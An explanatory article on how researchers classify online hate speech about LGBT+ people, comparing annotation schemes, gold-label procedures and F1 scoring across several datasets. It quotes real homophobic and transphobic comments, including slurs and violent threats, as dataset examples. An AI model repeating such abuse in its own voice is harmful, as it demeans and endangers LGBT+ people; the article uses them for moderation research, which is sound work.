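# Classifying Hate Speech About LGBT+ People: Category Schemes and Annotator Disagreement

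## What does it mean to classify speech about LGBT+ people?

Classifying speech about LGBT+ people means sorting posts and comments that concern lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people, and other sexual and gender minorities, into a fixed list of categories. The categories are typically homophobic abuse, transphobic abuse, replies that argue against abuse, and everything else. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe classification as "assigning a category to an input". Here the input is a post or comment, and a computer program called a classifier assigns the category, because social media platforms receive far more text than their staff could read.

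People called annotators usually read several thousand comments and assign a category to each one. The program learns to imitate their choices, so its behaviour depends heavily on which categories they could choose from and on what happened when they disagreed.

### Why "hate" and "not hate" are too few

Most research on hate speech uses only two categories. Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification*, argue that this doesn't meet the needs of people who use classification systems. Platform moderators choose between issuing a warning, deleting the content and suspending the account, often based on how severe the content is. Police and organisations that take reports of hate speech want to know which groups receive the most abuse, and they need to find incitement to violence quickly because it may indicate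 immediate danger.

The law makes similar distinctions. The Council of Europe's *Combating Hate Speech* (2022), a recommendation to its member states, reserves criminal law for the most serious expressions, leaves others to civil or administrative law, and proposes education and counter-speech for what is offensive but lawful. It lists "LGBTI-phobic threats" and "LGBTI-phobic public insults" separately among the expressions that states should define in criminal law, and attaches conditions only to the insults.

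Moderators should leave up counter-speech, meaning replies that dispute or condemn abuse, but these replies often repeat the abuse. Someone who writes "Calling gay people a disease is disgusting" has put "gay people" and "disease" side by side, just as the original abuser did. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, compared 1,826 hateful or false statements with replies to them and found that the longest run of words common to both averaged 3.44 words. A program that goes by the words alone will remove the reply along with the abuse. A two-category scheme can label such replies "not hate", but they are then mixed with thousands of unrelated comments, and nobody can easily check how often the classifier gets them wrong.

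### One comment, from collection to gold label

Suppose a viewer comments on a news video about a same-sex wedding: "Marriage is a man and a woman. The rest is a disease."

Researchers first have to find the speech they want to classify. Random sampling would bring in mostly irrelevant comments, so they search where they expect abuse. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse. They found that 73 used keyword searches, 26 took comments posted to chosen pages or accounts, and 25 followed chosen users (some combined these methods). A search for "gay" would miss the wedding comment, which never uses the word, but collecting every comment under the video would catch it. Chakravarthi, Priyadharshini and colleagues (2021) used this second method in *Dataset for Identification of Homophobia and Transophobia in Multilingual YouTube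 Comments*, gathering comments in English, Tamil and a mixture of the two from videos on themes such as "Gay Prank" and "legalizing homosexuality".

Chakravarthi and colleagues had at least three trained volunteers label each comment. The volunteers all identified as LGBT+ or as allies, and they could see the neighbouring comments for context. Suppose two of three annotators decide, because of the word "disease", that the wedding comment is homophobic derogation, which is content that demeans people for their sexual orientation without threatening them. The third sees a blunt opinion about marriage and chooses the neutral category. An agreement coefficient measures how closely the annotators' labels match across the whole dataset, after correcting for matches expected by chance.

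A classifier normally learns from one label per comment, so the researchers must turn three answers into one. The result is the gold label, which everyone then treats as correct. Wang and colleagues found 48 datasets that take a simple majority vote, 27 that bring in extra annotators, 8 that settle disputes in meetings and 9 that throw disputed items away. The wedding comment could come out differently under each:

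- A vote makes it homophobic derogation, two to one.
- An extra annotator might side with the third person and leave the count level.
- In a meeting, either side might persuade the other.
- Under the last rule it disappears from the data.

Chakravarthi and colleagues held meetings to discuss disputed comments, and discarded a comment only if the discussion failed. Wang and colleagues think meetings are more robust than voting, which leaves the reasons for a dispute unexamined. They also warn that discarding disputed comments removes the ambiguous cases a classifier will have to handle in practice. Whichever rule researchers adopt, the finished dataset usually gives each comment a single label. Unless they also publish each annotator's answers, nobody can see that, for example, a third of the annotators disagreed.

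### Training and scoring

The researchers now divide the labelled comments. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) used a common split for one of its datasets: 80% for training, 10% for choosing between versions of the program, and 10% for the final test. During training, the program predicts a label for each comment, compares it with the gold label, and adjusts its internal numbers to bring the next prediction closer. If the wedding comment is in the training portion, it makes the program slightly more likely to treat "disease" in such a context as derogation.

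The test uses comments that were not used to train the program, so researchers have to check for duplicates. Paschalides and colleagues had to remove 14.7% of the training texts from one of the four datasets they studied because copies or lightly edited versions also appeared in the held-out data. Some systems skip training, since a large language model can classify comments using a list of categories in its instructions. Researchers still need gold labels to score its answers.

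If the wedding comment had been in the test set, a classifier that labeled it "neutral" would have been marked wrong, even though one of the three annotators also labeled it "neutral".

Counting errors is not enough, because abuse is rare in most collections. In the English part of Chakravarthi and colleagues' dataset, 289 of 4,946 comments carry a homophobic or transphobic label. A program that never flagged anything would be right 94% of the time. Researchers therefore report precision and recall. In the wording of Jurafsky's lecture slides, precision is the percentage of selected items that are correct, and recall the percentage of correct items that are selected. Take 100 unseen comments, 10 of which have the gold label "derogation":

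| | Gold label: derogation | Gold label: anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the comment | 6 | 6 |
| Classifier does not flag it | 4 | 84 |

The classifier flags 12 comments and is right about 6, so its precision is 6/12, or 0.50. It finds 6 of the 10 derogatory comments, so its recall is 6/10, or 0.60. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / 1.10 ≈ 0.55

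This formula pulls the result towards the lower of the two numbers. A program that flagged all 100 comments would have a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average of those numbers is 0.55, the same as for the classifier in the table, but the program's F1 is 0.18. With more than one category, researchers often calculate F1 for each and take the plain average, called the macro F1, so that a rare category counts as much as a common one. In the table, "anything else" has an F1 of 0.94, and the macro F1 is 0.74.

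Real systems also trade precision against recall. On posts from Twitter and Gab, Paschalides and colleagues found that the language model GPT-5.6 Luna caught 94% of the hateful ones, but only 49% of its flags were correct. GPT-6 Sol caught 78%, and 64% of its flags were correct. Sol has the higher F1 score, at roughly 0.70 to Luna's 0.64. But F1 weights false alarms and misses equally, and a platform need not. A false alarm can silence legitimate speech, including counter-speech, while a miss leaves the targets of abuse exposed. Luna might suit a platform whose staff check every flag, but would be a poor choice for one that deletes flagged posts automatically.

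### Whom a comment attacks, and what it does

"Homophobic" and "transphobic" describe the target of a comment, while "derogation" and "threat" describe the act. The wedding comment derogates gay people. "Someone should wait outside and break their legs", under the same video, has the same target but is threatening content, meaning that it states, urges or supports harm. Either act could also target transgender people, so the target and the act can't be inferred from each other. A scheme that labels only the target would put both comments in the same category. Chakravarthi and colleagues classify the target first and then the act, which yields four abusive categories out of their seven.

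Classifiers also seem to be better at identifying the group a text refers to than the kind of abuse it contains. Paschalides and colleagues tested six configurations of what they call decision models, programs that choose one answer from a supplied list. All six scored above 0.92 in macro F1 at identifying the group, from seven options that included gay people and trans people, but none scored above 0.54 at identifying the kind of abuse. This is likely because many texts name the group outright, while the reader has to judge the kind of abuse. The comparison is rough because the two tasks used different datasets. The group task used short sentences that researchers had written as tests, while in the abuse dataset, three of the six possible answers together covered under 5% of the texts.

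### One label or several

Now take a second comment: "Gays and trans people are all sick in the head." It insults two groups in one breath.

In a multi-class scheme, each comment gets exactly one category, so an annotator must choose between homophobic and transphobic derogation even when a comment contains both. Annotators who understand the comment in the same way may still choose different labels, perhaps because one goes by the group mentioned first and another by the group that seems worse off. The scheme then creates an apparent disagreement about the comment. A multi-label scheme lets annotators select both categories.

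Multi-class schemes are still used for anti-LGBT+ content. *MemeScouts@LT-EDI 2026* (2026), one team's entry in a competition to classify hateful memes, includes instructions for a language model to return only one label, picking the closest if unsure: Homophobia, Transphobia or Non_Anti_LGBT. No single label is correct for a meme that mocks gay and trans people together. Of the 135 datasets Wang and colleagues surveyed, 34 have two categories, 24 are multi-class and only 4 are multi-label. Another 54 arrange their labels in levels, from general to specific.

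Multi-label schemes also have drawbacks. Bäumler and colleagues describe two common ways to train a classifier on them. The first trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label, which is simple but ignores that some labels tend to occur together. The second treats every combination of labels as its own category. Four labels can make 16 combinations, and many will have hardly any examples to learn from.

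The choice of labels also matters. Suppose the four labels are "homophobic", "transphobic", "derogation" and "threat", and a comment insults gay people and threatens trans people. All four labels apply, but they don't show which group was threatened. Labels that combine target and act, such as "transphobic threat", avoid this problem.

### What counts as hate speech

All these categories depend on the term "hate speech", which has no universal definition in international human rights law, according to the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech*. For its own work, the UN uses a broad definition: communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about people because of who they are. It counts sexual orientation among the relevant characteristics. A code of conduct between the European Commission and internet companies was far narrower. Its wording before a January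 2025 revision, reproduced in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025), defined hate speech as conduct "publicly inciting to violence or hatred" on grounds of race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. The wedding comment is hate speech under the UN definition because it calls same-sex marriage a disease. The code's older wording excludes it, whether or not it incites hatred, because sexual orientation is not among the listed grounds.

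Dataset builders have not agreed on a definition of hate speech either. Wang and colleagues found that 71 of their 135 datasets use an earlier definition, 41 have their own and 23 have none. One lasting dispute is whether hate speech can target anyone or only vulnerable groups. Of the datasets that Paschalides and colleagues compared, one excludes heterosexual people as targets, while another includes any person or group attacked for an innate characteristic. "Straight people are disgusting" would count as hate only in the second.

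Including the definition in a model's instructions does not reliably improve its agreement with the gold labels. When Paschalides and colleagues tried this, up to 28% of a model's answers changed. Agreement rose significantly in 8 of 28 comparisons and fell significantly in another 8. Some of the declines may have occurred because the model followed the written definition where the annotators had not.

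## How does the seven-category scheme separate derogation, threats, counter-speech and neutral content?

Researchers can use the scheme of Chakravarthi and colleagues at three levels of detail. The three-class version labels a comment homophobic, transphobic or "non-anti-LGBT+", which covers everything else. The five-class version divides that last class into counter-speech, hope speech (content that offers support or encouragement) and "none of the above". The seven-class version also divides homophobic and transphobic comments each into derogation and threats. The examples below come from the dataset, with the authors' own translations of those not in English.

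| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Homophobic derogation | Slurs, stereotypes and contempt, open or implied, about lesbian, gay and bisexual people | "This is actually Disease" |
| Homophobic threatening | A wish to harm them, or support for harming them, including rape, exposure of private details and telling someone to commit suicide | "Dogs like this should be shot" |
| Transphobic derogation | Slurs, stereotypes and contempt, open or implied, about transgender people | "Body is female... But brain is male... Genetic disorder" |
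| Transphobic threatening | Discussing, urging or planning harmful treatment of transgender people | "We should beat these kind of transgenders with boot" |
| Counter-speech | A non-aggressive reply that criticises or refutes earlier abuse | "We should respect others feeling" |
| Hope speech | Support, reassurance, inspiration or empathy | "God will be with you" |
| None of the above | Everything else, including abuse that is not anti-LGBT+ | "The beach locations are awesome" |

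The scheme is multi-class at every level, so each comment gets one category. For the few comments that seemed both homophobic and transphobic, the annotators "picked the most prevalent one being homophobia", which can only lower the transphobic count.

"Homophobic" is also a broad label. Chakravarthi and colleagues recognise that hostility to lesbians, gay men and bisexual people can differ, but they put all three under homophobia, so the labels cannot be used to measure how much of the abuse was about bisexual people. They kept transphobia separate, partly because a gay person can be transphobic and partly because India legally recognises trans people but does not let same-sex couples marry.

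Derogation is also a broad category. The scheme distinguishes slurs from demeaning claims, such as the claim that all gay men are promiscuous, but merges the two for annotation. The merged category includes "that's so gay" as a remark about anything uncool. An insult to a straight man can therefore be homophobic derogation if it uses gayness as the insult.

### A scheme adapted from research on misogyny

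Chakravarthi and colleagues based their categories on the work of Guest, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), who labelled Reddit posts and comments in *An Expert Annotated Dataset for the Detection of Online Misogyny*. Guest and colleagues first separated misogynistic from non-misogynistic content. They divided misogynistic content into pejoratives, derogation, personal attacks, and "treatment", which covers statements about how women should be treated. The non-misogynistic categories were counter-speech, personal attacks without misogyny, and "none of the categories". A third level added finer distinctions, such as between derogation of women's intelligence and of their morals.

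Much of the wording is the same as in Guest and colleagues, apart from the target. Their example of a threat, "Feminists deserve to be shot", becomes "Gays deserve to be shot dead". Their example of counter-speech, "That's incredibly sexist", becomes "That's terribly homophobic". Hope speech is an added category, taken from a dataset that Chakravarthi had published the year before.

The largest change in the LGBT+ scheme is that each post gets only one label. Guest and colleagues let annotators give an entry several labels, as long as all were misogynistic or all were non-misogynistic, and had them highlight the words behind each one. A post with a slur and a threat could carry both labels. In the LGBT+ scheme's published examples, the threat label takes priority, so annotators labelled a call to kill "these transgender bastard" as threatening only. That suits a moderator who needs to find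 threats quickly, but the derogation counts leave out any derogation that came with a threat.

### From 22,824 comments to 15,141

Chakravarthi and colleagues collected 22,824 comments between August 2020 and February 2021. They used comments on prank videos and on videos in which popular YouTubers explain LGBT+ topics. They avoided comments on people's own coming-out stories because these contained personal information. Tamil videos on the subject were hard to find, and most of those from news and other popular channels portrayed trans people as exploiters who start fights, which probably influenced viewers' comments.

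A language-identification program sorted the comments into English, Tamil and a mixture of the two, and the annotators removed those it had missorted. Comments with unresolved disputes over their labels were also discarded. Together, these steps removed 7,683 comments and left 15,141. The paper gives no separate figures for the two steps, so the number of disputed comments discarded is unknown.

Annotators were harder to find than comments. Even Tamil speakers living in Europe and the United States declined, fearing that others would assume they were LGBT+. Volunteers labelled comments in online forms of up to 100, and more than 20 volunteers dropped out after two forms. Seven people stayed to label the Tamil and Tamil-English comments, and three members of a university LGBT society in Galway, Ireland, labelled the English ones. The Tamil speakers received 30 minutes of training, which included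 videos about the lives of LGBT+ people.

According to the paper, "more than three" annotators had to agree before a label was accepted. Only three people annotated the English comments, so the phrase presumably means three or more, in which case every English comment without a unanimous label went to a meeting.

The first author, who had developed the scheme, led these online meetings of annotators and authors. Guest and colleagues had used almost the same procedure, also led by the scheme's designer. Having the designer lead should make the gold labels more consistent with the written definitions, but it also gives one person's reading of them a lot of influence over the hardest comments, particularly when the other participants are volunteers with half an hour of training.

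### "Nine" and "sissy"

Some comments made no sense without local knowledge. The number nine (*ombothu* in Tamil) is an insult, which the authors had to explain to the Irish annotators. "Sissy", by contrast, was usually a polite, affectionate word for "sister" in the comments, so an annotator who relied on ordinary English usage would have mistaken a friendly greeting for homophobia. Another commenter told someone that he looked like a person from the film *Dostana*. This was a way of calling him gay, because the film's main characters pretend to be gay to get a house.

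The insult "nine" doesn't by itself identify which group is being targeted. The scheme's definitions list "9" among the transphobic slurs, but elsewhere in the paper the authors describe it as an insult to all LGBT+ people. The annotators labelled "You mental nine get lost" transphobic. They labelled "go you nine, why are you living?" a homophobic threat because they inferred from earlier comments that the target was gay. A classifier given only the second comment labelled it a transphobic threat. The authors counted this as an error but conceded that the answer "is also true".

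Spelling also made annotation harder. People who write Tamil in the Roman alphabet have no standard spelling to follow, and some Tamil words, such as *pool*, a vulgar word for penis, then look like English ones. Annotators had to read some comments several times, and they agreed least often on the Tamil-English part of the data.

### Two threats in English

The finished dataset is very uneven:

| Category | English | Tamil | Tamil-English | Total |
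|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homophobic derogation | 262 | 661 | 408 | 1,331 |
| Homophobic threatening | 14 | 62 | 57 | 133 |
| Transphobic derogation | 11 | 170 | 105 | 286 |
| Transphobic threatening | 2 | 63 | 79 | 144 |
| Counter-speech | 486 | 336 | 281 | 1,103 |
| Hope speech | 687 | 335 | 317 | 1,339 |
| None of the above | 3,484 | 2,534 | 4,787 | 10,805 |
| All comments | 4,946 | 4,161 | 6,034 | 15,141 |

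"None of the above" accounts for 71% of the comments. Abuse makes up 23% of the Tamil part but only 6% of the English part, where hope speech is more than twice as common as abuse. The authors suspect that YouTube had already deleted or blocked much of the English abuse. If so, the abuse that remains in the English data is mainly what YouTube's systems missed.

Only 13 English comments are transphobic, and 2 of those are threats. Chakravarthi and colleagues tested their classifiers by dividing the data into five parts and holding out each part in turn. Two comments can appear in at most two parts, so at least three of the five tests contained no English transphobic threats. Any classifier's score for that category in English is therefore close to meaningless. The Tamil and Tamil-English data have 63 and 79 such comments, which is still few, but enough to learn something from.

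### Threat or derogation?

The scheme defines transphobic threats much more broadly than homophobic threats. A homophobic threat expresses a desire to hurt people or supports violence against them. A transphobic threat is anything that "discusses, advocates, incites, or plans unfavorable or detrimental treatment" of transgender people.

The homophobic and transphobic definitions of a threat seem to differ by accident, because they borrow different wording from Guest and colleagues' scheme. In that scheme, "treatment" covers both threatening language and disrespectful action, such as a man saying what he would let his girlfriend do. The homophobic definition closely follows the wording for threatening language, while the transphobic definition follows the wording for the whole category. Under a literal reading, "Trans women should be banned from women's toilets" is a transphobic threat, but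 a call for the same ban on lesbians is at most homophobic derogation.

The annotators may not have read the definitions so literally. They labelled "We should not let lesbians live in our country" as threatening because, according to the paper, the comment endangers a basic right. By that reasoning, the call for a toilet ban could be a threat in both cases.

Still, the counts differ in the direction the definitions would suggest. Threats make up a third of the transphobic comments (144 of 430) and one in eleven of the homophobic ones (133 of 1,464). Commenters may have threatened trans people more often. The published examples are violent, and one proposes stabbing people in the street or poisoning their water. But the wider definition would also raise the transphobic figure, and the counts don't show how much each contributes to the gap.

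Religious warnings are also difficult to classify. One commenter told a woman to read the Bible and warned, "Jesus coming soon to destroy your country", citing homosexuality as the reason. The annotators labelled this a homophobic threat, but they labelled "This is how the end times will be" as homophobic derogation. They also applied the derogation label to a comment that Eve, not Steve, was made for Adam.

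These choices are defensible, since the first comment predicts destruction for the reader's own country, the second treats homosexuality as a sign of the end without saying who will suffer, and the third predicts nothing. But a homophobic threat is defined as expressing a desire for harm or support for it, and someone who predicts divine punishment may hope for it, dread it or want to save the reader from it. The label therefore depends on a guess about the writer's attitude. A platform that sends threats to the police probably shouldn't put the first comment in the same category as "Dogs like this should be shot".

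### Counter-speech or hope speech?

The definitions separate counter-speech, which responds to abuse, from hope speech, which encourages people. The paper's example of hope speech is someone who had a hard time at school, finds college better and tells others to hang on, which is clearly not a rebuttal.

Many of the real comments are harder to classify. "Homosexuals are natural" is labelled hope speech in the dataset because it supports LGBT+ people and gives them hope. But Chakravarthi and colleagues report that most of the homophobic comments called LGBT+ people unnatural, and that counter-speech typically responded by pointing to homosexuality among animals. "Homosexuals are natural" is the conclusion of that argument, so if it followed a comment calling homosexuality unnatural, it fits the definition of counter-speech better than that of hope speech.

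"We should respect others feeling", by contrast, is labelled as counter-speech. It makes no claim about LGBT+ people and doesn't mention any abuse, so only its place in the conversation could make it a rebuttal. The annotators also labelled "love had no gender don't hurt them" as counter-speech, but they labelled the similar comment "love doesn't need a gender" as hope speech, perhaps because only the first asks people not to hurt anyone. Supporters of two Tamil political parties wrote that their party backed the rights of sexual minorities, and statements of this kind appear in both categories.

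Guest and colleagues ran into a similar problem with only one category. Their annotators originally gave 188 counter-speech labels, of which 10 remained after the meetings. One annotator had supplied 39% of the original labels. Guest and colleagues concluded that annotators needed time to learn the difference between a comment that is favourable to women and one that answers misogyny. In the LGBT+ dataset, 7% of comments are counter-speech, compared with 0.2% of the labels in theirs. Videos about homosexuality may well provoke more argument than an ordinary Reddit thread. Part of the difference could also come from a lower threshold for counter-speech in the LGBT+ dataset, since "We should respect others feeling" looks like a comment whose label Guest and colleagues' meetings would have removed.

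Chakravarthi and colleagues also required counter-speech to be non-aggressive and to offer "fact-based arguments", which Guest and colleagues did not. Similar conditions are common in research on writing replies to hate speech, and the survey *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) still defines counter-speech as "non-aggressive, informed textual responses". Applied strictly, these conditions would exclude one of Chakravarthi and colleagues' own examples, "What you said is unacceptable", because it contains no facts. An angry defence of gay people would fit only "none of the above".

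Other researchers have treated hope speech and counter-speech as related. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), a study of YouTube comments on US cable news, defines hope speech partly by its ability to defuse hostility and places it within the tradition of counter-speech research. In *Characterizing Network Structure of Anti-Trans Actors on TikTok*, Leitner, Morstatter and colleagues (2025) borrowed both ideas for their own scheme but let one video count as both a celebration of trans people and a refutation of their opponents. Allowing both labels seems better for a comment like "Homosexuals are natural", which can celebrate gay people and refute their opponents at the same time.

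Confusing counter-speech with hope speech matters little to moderators, since both kinds of comment should stay up. But researchers counting how often people answer abuse will probably miss some answers that were labelled as hope speech. The confusion also affects classifier scores, because macro F1 gives each of these categories the same weight as either kind of threat. A program that mixes them up loses points for a distinction that the annotators may not have drawn consistently.

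### What "none of the above" contains

Most comments in the last category, "None of the above", are harmless, such as thanks for a good video or a question about where the beach is. But the category also includes crude sexual insults unrelated to LGBT+ people and comments that discriminate against Tamils, so a platform can't treat everything in it as acceptable.

Ordinary insults aimed at LGBT+ people are harder to classify. Guest and colleagues had a separate category for attacks on a woman that are not misogynistic, such as calling Hillary Clinton an idiot who has no clue. Chakravarthi and colleagues have no equivalent. If a viewer calls a gay YouTuber an idiot, the annotator must either label the insult homophobic because of its target or put it in "none of the above" because of its wording. The annotators labelled "She is worse than the dog" as homophobic derogation, apparently because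 the woman was a lesbian, though the same words could insult anyone.

The neutral category also holds comments about LGBT+ people that take no clear side. In one, the commenter asks whether the uploader put "transgender" in the title to get views. Another commenter writes that a few bad trans people give the whole community a bad name, which could be an attack on some trans people or a defence of the rest. A very similar comment, that nobody should blame all trans people for what one person did, is labelled counter-speech. Leitner and colleagues avoid this middle ground by calling content neutral only if it is irrelevant to trans issues. They label everything relevant as pro-trans or anti-trans, so the question about the title would have to get one of those labels.

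The difference between neutral and abusive comments can be small, as two comments about begging show. One complains that "they" are a nuisance on buses, asking for ten rupees and cursing anyone who refuses. The annotators labelled it transphobic. The other, from the Tamil-English part of the data, says "they are begging but they are harassing" and was labelled "none of the above". Perhaps the surrounding comments showed that the second writer meant someone else, or perhaps two groups of annotators, each working on its own part of the data, applied the labels differently.

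The three-class version removes some of these problems by merging counter-speech, hope speech and "none of the above". *MemeScouts@LT-EDI 2026* does this for memes by instructing the language model to label any meme that mocks homophobia or transphobia as Non_Anti_LGBT, along with memes on unrelated subjects. The model no longer has to tell encouragement from rebuttal. But the merged score can't show how often the model misclassifies rebuttals as abuse, and the begging comments are as hard to classify as before.

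## How do other schemes divide the same content?

The seven-category scheme records both whom a comment attacks and what kind of abuse it contains. Other researchers have labelled similar posts for only one of these, or for something else, such as whether a post contains a stereotype.

### Which group does the post attack?

In *HOMO-MEX*, Vásquez, Andersen and colleagues (2023) labelled tweets in Mexican Spanish by the group each one attacks. They searched for nouns that refer to LGBT+ people, from "gay" and "trans" to slurs such as *joto*, and collected 706,886 tweets posted between 2012 and 2022. Annotators labelled 11,000 of these.

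In the first round, annotators chose one of three labels for each tweet: LGBT+phobic (1,339 tweets), not LGBT+phobic (6,853) or irrelevant to the LGBT+ community (2,808). They needed the third label because many of the search words have other meanings. *Loca*, for example, can simply mean a crazy woman.

In the second round, another group of annotators gave each phobic tweet every label that applied from a list of five: gayphobia (1,128), transphobia (117), lesbophobia (106), biphobia (13) and other (96). "Gayphobia" covers only hostility to gay men who are not transgender, which keeps it distinct from the other labels. The five counts total 1,460, only 121 more than the number of phobic tweets, so most of these tweets have just one label.

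This scheme can show who receives the abuse, whereas Chakravarthi and colleagues put hostility to lesbians, gay men and bisexual people under one heading. But a separate label is of little use without examples. The word "bi" or a variant of it appears in 3,330 of the tweets, yet only 13 tweets are labelled biphobic, and 3 of those are in the test data.

Four people read each tweet, two of them LGBT+ and two heterosexual. If a tweet would be phobic coming from an outsider but not from an LGBT+ person, they were supposed to give the author the benefit of the doubt. They don't seem to have always done so. One tweet labeled "LGBT+phobic" reads, in the paper's translation, "Im such a fag when it comes to pain". The writer is talking about himself and could well be gay. Vásquez and colleagues justify the label by saying he associates LGBT+ people with weakness.

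The five labels don't record the kind of abuse, so a joke about gay men and a death threat against one both count as gayphobia. This was deliberate. Entrants to a competition based on the task, described in *Resumen de HOMO-MEX en Iberlef 2023* (2023), had to build programs that find phobic content "regardless of whether it is expressed aggressively or subtly". Vásquez and colleagues suggest that future datasets add categories such as "derogatory", "threatening" and "humor remark". The next year's competition, described in *Overview of HOMO-MEX at IberLEF 2024* (Calvo Castro, Alcántara Medina and colleagues, 2024), also included a task on song lyrics. The benefit of the doubt is harder to apply to lyrics, since the "I" of a song may be a character.

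### A family tree of targets

Fortuna, Rocha da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *A Hierarchically-Labeled Portuguese Hate Speech Dataset*, also classified tweets by target, but they arranged the targets in a hierarchy of 81 categories that covers all hate speech. "Hate speech" is at the top, above broad types such as racism, sexism and homophobia, which divide into narrower groups. A category can have more than one parent, and a tweet in a category also belongs to every category above it. "Lesbians" comes under both "homosexuals" and "women", so a tweet attacking lesbians counts as both homophobic and sexist.

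This arrangement makes rare categories useful for training. For example, tweets that attack fat women can help train a program to detect sexism in general, even if there are too few of them to train a program for that category alone.

The hierarchy has no category for transphobia. It places "trans women" under both "women" and "transsexuals", which in turn come under sexism, defined as hate speech based on gender. Collecting all the anti-LGBT+ tweets therefore means taking the whole homophobia branch and the relevant categories from the sexism branch. The published counts also break the hierarchy's rule, since they list 26 tweets as attacking trans women but only 14 under the parent category "transsexuals".

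The dataset has 5,668 tweets, of which 1,228 contain hate speech. Student volunteers had labelled every tweet as hate or not hate. Separately, one researcher with training in social psychology created the categories while reading the tweets and then labelled all of them. A second person labelled 500 as a check. The hierarchy therefore contains the groups that one researcher noticed in tweets mostly from early 2017, including "feminist men", a category based on a single tweet.

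The share of tweets targeting lesbians differs widely between these two datasets, probably more because of the search terms than because of differences between Mexico and the Portuguese-speaking world. In the Portuguese data, 248 of the 322 homophobic tweets (77%) target lesbians, compared with 106 of the 1,339 phobic tweets (8%) in the Mexican data. Fortuna and colleagues searched for *fufas* and *sapatão*, both slurs for lesbians, while the slurs that returned the most tweets in the Mexican search were words for gay men.

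### Attitude towards a keyword

HOMO-LAT, a 2025 competition that followed the HOMO-MEX competitions, classifies posts by attitude instead of by target. *Overview of HOMO-LAT at IberLEF 2025* (Bel-Enguix, Gómez-Adorno and colleagues, 2025) describes its material as Reddit posts from 19 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Each post comes with a keyword, such as "gay" or "trans", and a label for whether the post is positive, negative or neutral towards that keyword.

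*PLD at HOMO-LAT 2025* (Olivert-Iserte, Caballero-García-Alcaide and Guijarro-Martínez, 2025), an account of one team's entry, reports 7,210 posts for training and development, all from Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Mexico, and two test sets of 3,588 and 5,475 posts. One test set came from the same four countries and the other from elsewhere, to test whether a program trained on some varieties of Spanish would work on others.

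Polarity towards a keyword is different from the tone of the post. The reply "Calling gay people a disease is disgusting" is angry, but the anger isn't directed at gay people. A scheme that labels polarity towards the keyword can in principle give this reply a different label from the abuse it answers.

Polarity also differs from hostility, and the labels may not always distinguish them. Olivert-Iserte and colleagues quote a training post labelled "negative" which, translated into English, begins "i wouldnt use tinder even if i were straight in the middle east" and then turns to being gay there. The opening reads like a remark about danger to gay people, with no sign of contempt for them. Another post, about a country that promotes itself as gay-friendly and earns tourist dollars that way, is labelled "positive". In both cases the annotators may have been judging whether the news was good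 or bad for gay people. If so, a moderator couldn't assume that a post labelled "negative" is abusive.

### Six kinds of toxicity, labelled by a program

*Detecting Harmful Online Conversational Content towards LGBTQIA+ Individuals* (Dacon, Shomer and colleagues, 2022) classifies comments by the kind of abuse they contain. It sorts 9,930 English Reddit comments about LGBT+ people using six labels that can overlap: toxicity (7,529 comments), identity attack (4,494), insult (2,244), obscene (1,590), severe toxicity (185) and threat (28).

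Detoxify, a program trained on comments that people had rated for an earlier series of competitions, assigned all of these labels. It gives each comment a score between 0 and 1 for each label, and Dacon and colleagues counted a label as present if its score was 0.5 or above. At most 15 crowd workers, all of them LGBT+ people, activists or allies in the United States, then rated a random sample of 1,000 comments to check the program's labels.

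Dacon and colleagues had no official definitions of the six labels and acknowledge that they can't be certain what each one means. In their examples, "Bisexuals are confused" scored 0.67 for insult and counts as one, but "trans lesbians are mentally ill" scored 0.45 and doesn't. It's hard to think of a definition of insult that includes the first but not the second. A classifier trained on these labels learns to imitate Detoxify, including oddities like this one, so a high test score mainly measures how closely it matches Detoxify.

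The labels also don't show which group was attacked. "Identity attack" applies equally to abuse of gay, bisexual and trans people, so a researcher who wants to know the target has to reread the text.

### Stereotypes and the words that carry abuse

In *QUEEREOTYPES*, Cignarella, Sanguinetti and colleagues (2024) labelled Italian posts "yes" or "no" for stereotypes about LGBT+ people. A claim that all gay men are promiscuous and a claim that trans people are mentally ill would both be "yes", so the dataset can't be used to count how often each stereotype appears.

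The corpus has two parts, with different additional labels:

- The Facebook part has 2,888 posts and comments with gold labels. Annotators also recorded hate speech and irony (yes or no), and aggressiveness and offensiveness (absent, weak or strong). Two linguists labelled everything and a third settled their disagreements.
- The Twitter part has 3,427 tweets with gold labels. Activists from an Italian LGBT+ association collected the tweets, and four researchers labelled them. Besides stereotypes, they recorded the writer's stance on a scale from −2 to +2, later reduced to against, neutral and in favour.

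Together that makes 6,315 texts, although the paper gives the total as 6,215.

Asking about stereotypes separately from hate speech is useful because people can repeat a stereotype without hostility. One Mexican tweet complains that there is no point in having gay friends if they don't give fashion advice. Annotators using the HOMO-MEX scheme had to decide whether this was LGBT+phobic, and they decided it was. The Italian Facebook scheme would let them answer "yes" to stereotype and "no" to hate speech. Stereotypes were rare in both parts of the corpus, at 5% of the Facebook texts and 7% of the tweets.

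McGiff and Nikolov (2024), in *Bridging the gap in online hate speech detection*, use a single label, marking each English tweet as homophobic or not. They borrowed the distinction between open hostility and subtler, "benevolent" prejudice from research on sexism, and deliberately counted both as homophobic. Three volunteers with a range of sexualities and gender identities labelled the tweets, and the majority decided. McGiff and Nikolov had wanted to include transphobia but couldn't find enough examples. They call the dataset "relatively small", though the largest of its kind in English that they know of, and don't give the number of tweets.

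Participants in HODI, a 2023 competition that Cignarella and colleagues mention as related work, had to decide whether Italian tweets about LGBT+ people were hateful and identify the words that made them so. Highlighting these words partly shows why an annotator chose a label. In "Marriage is a man and a woman. The rest is a disease", an annotator might highlight only "disease", the second sentence, or both sentences. Someone who highlights both probably objects to the opinion about marriage as well as the insult. The method works less well for implied abuse, because there may be no specific words to highlight.

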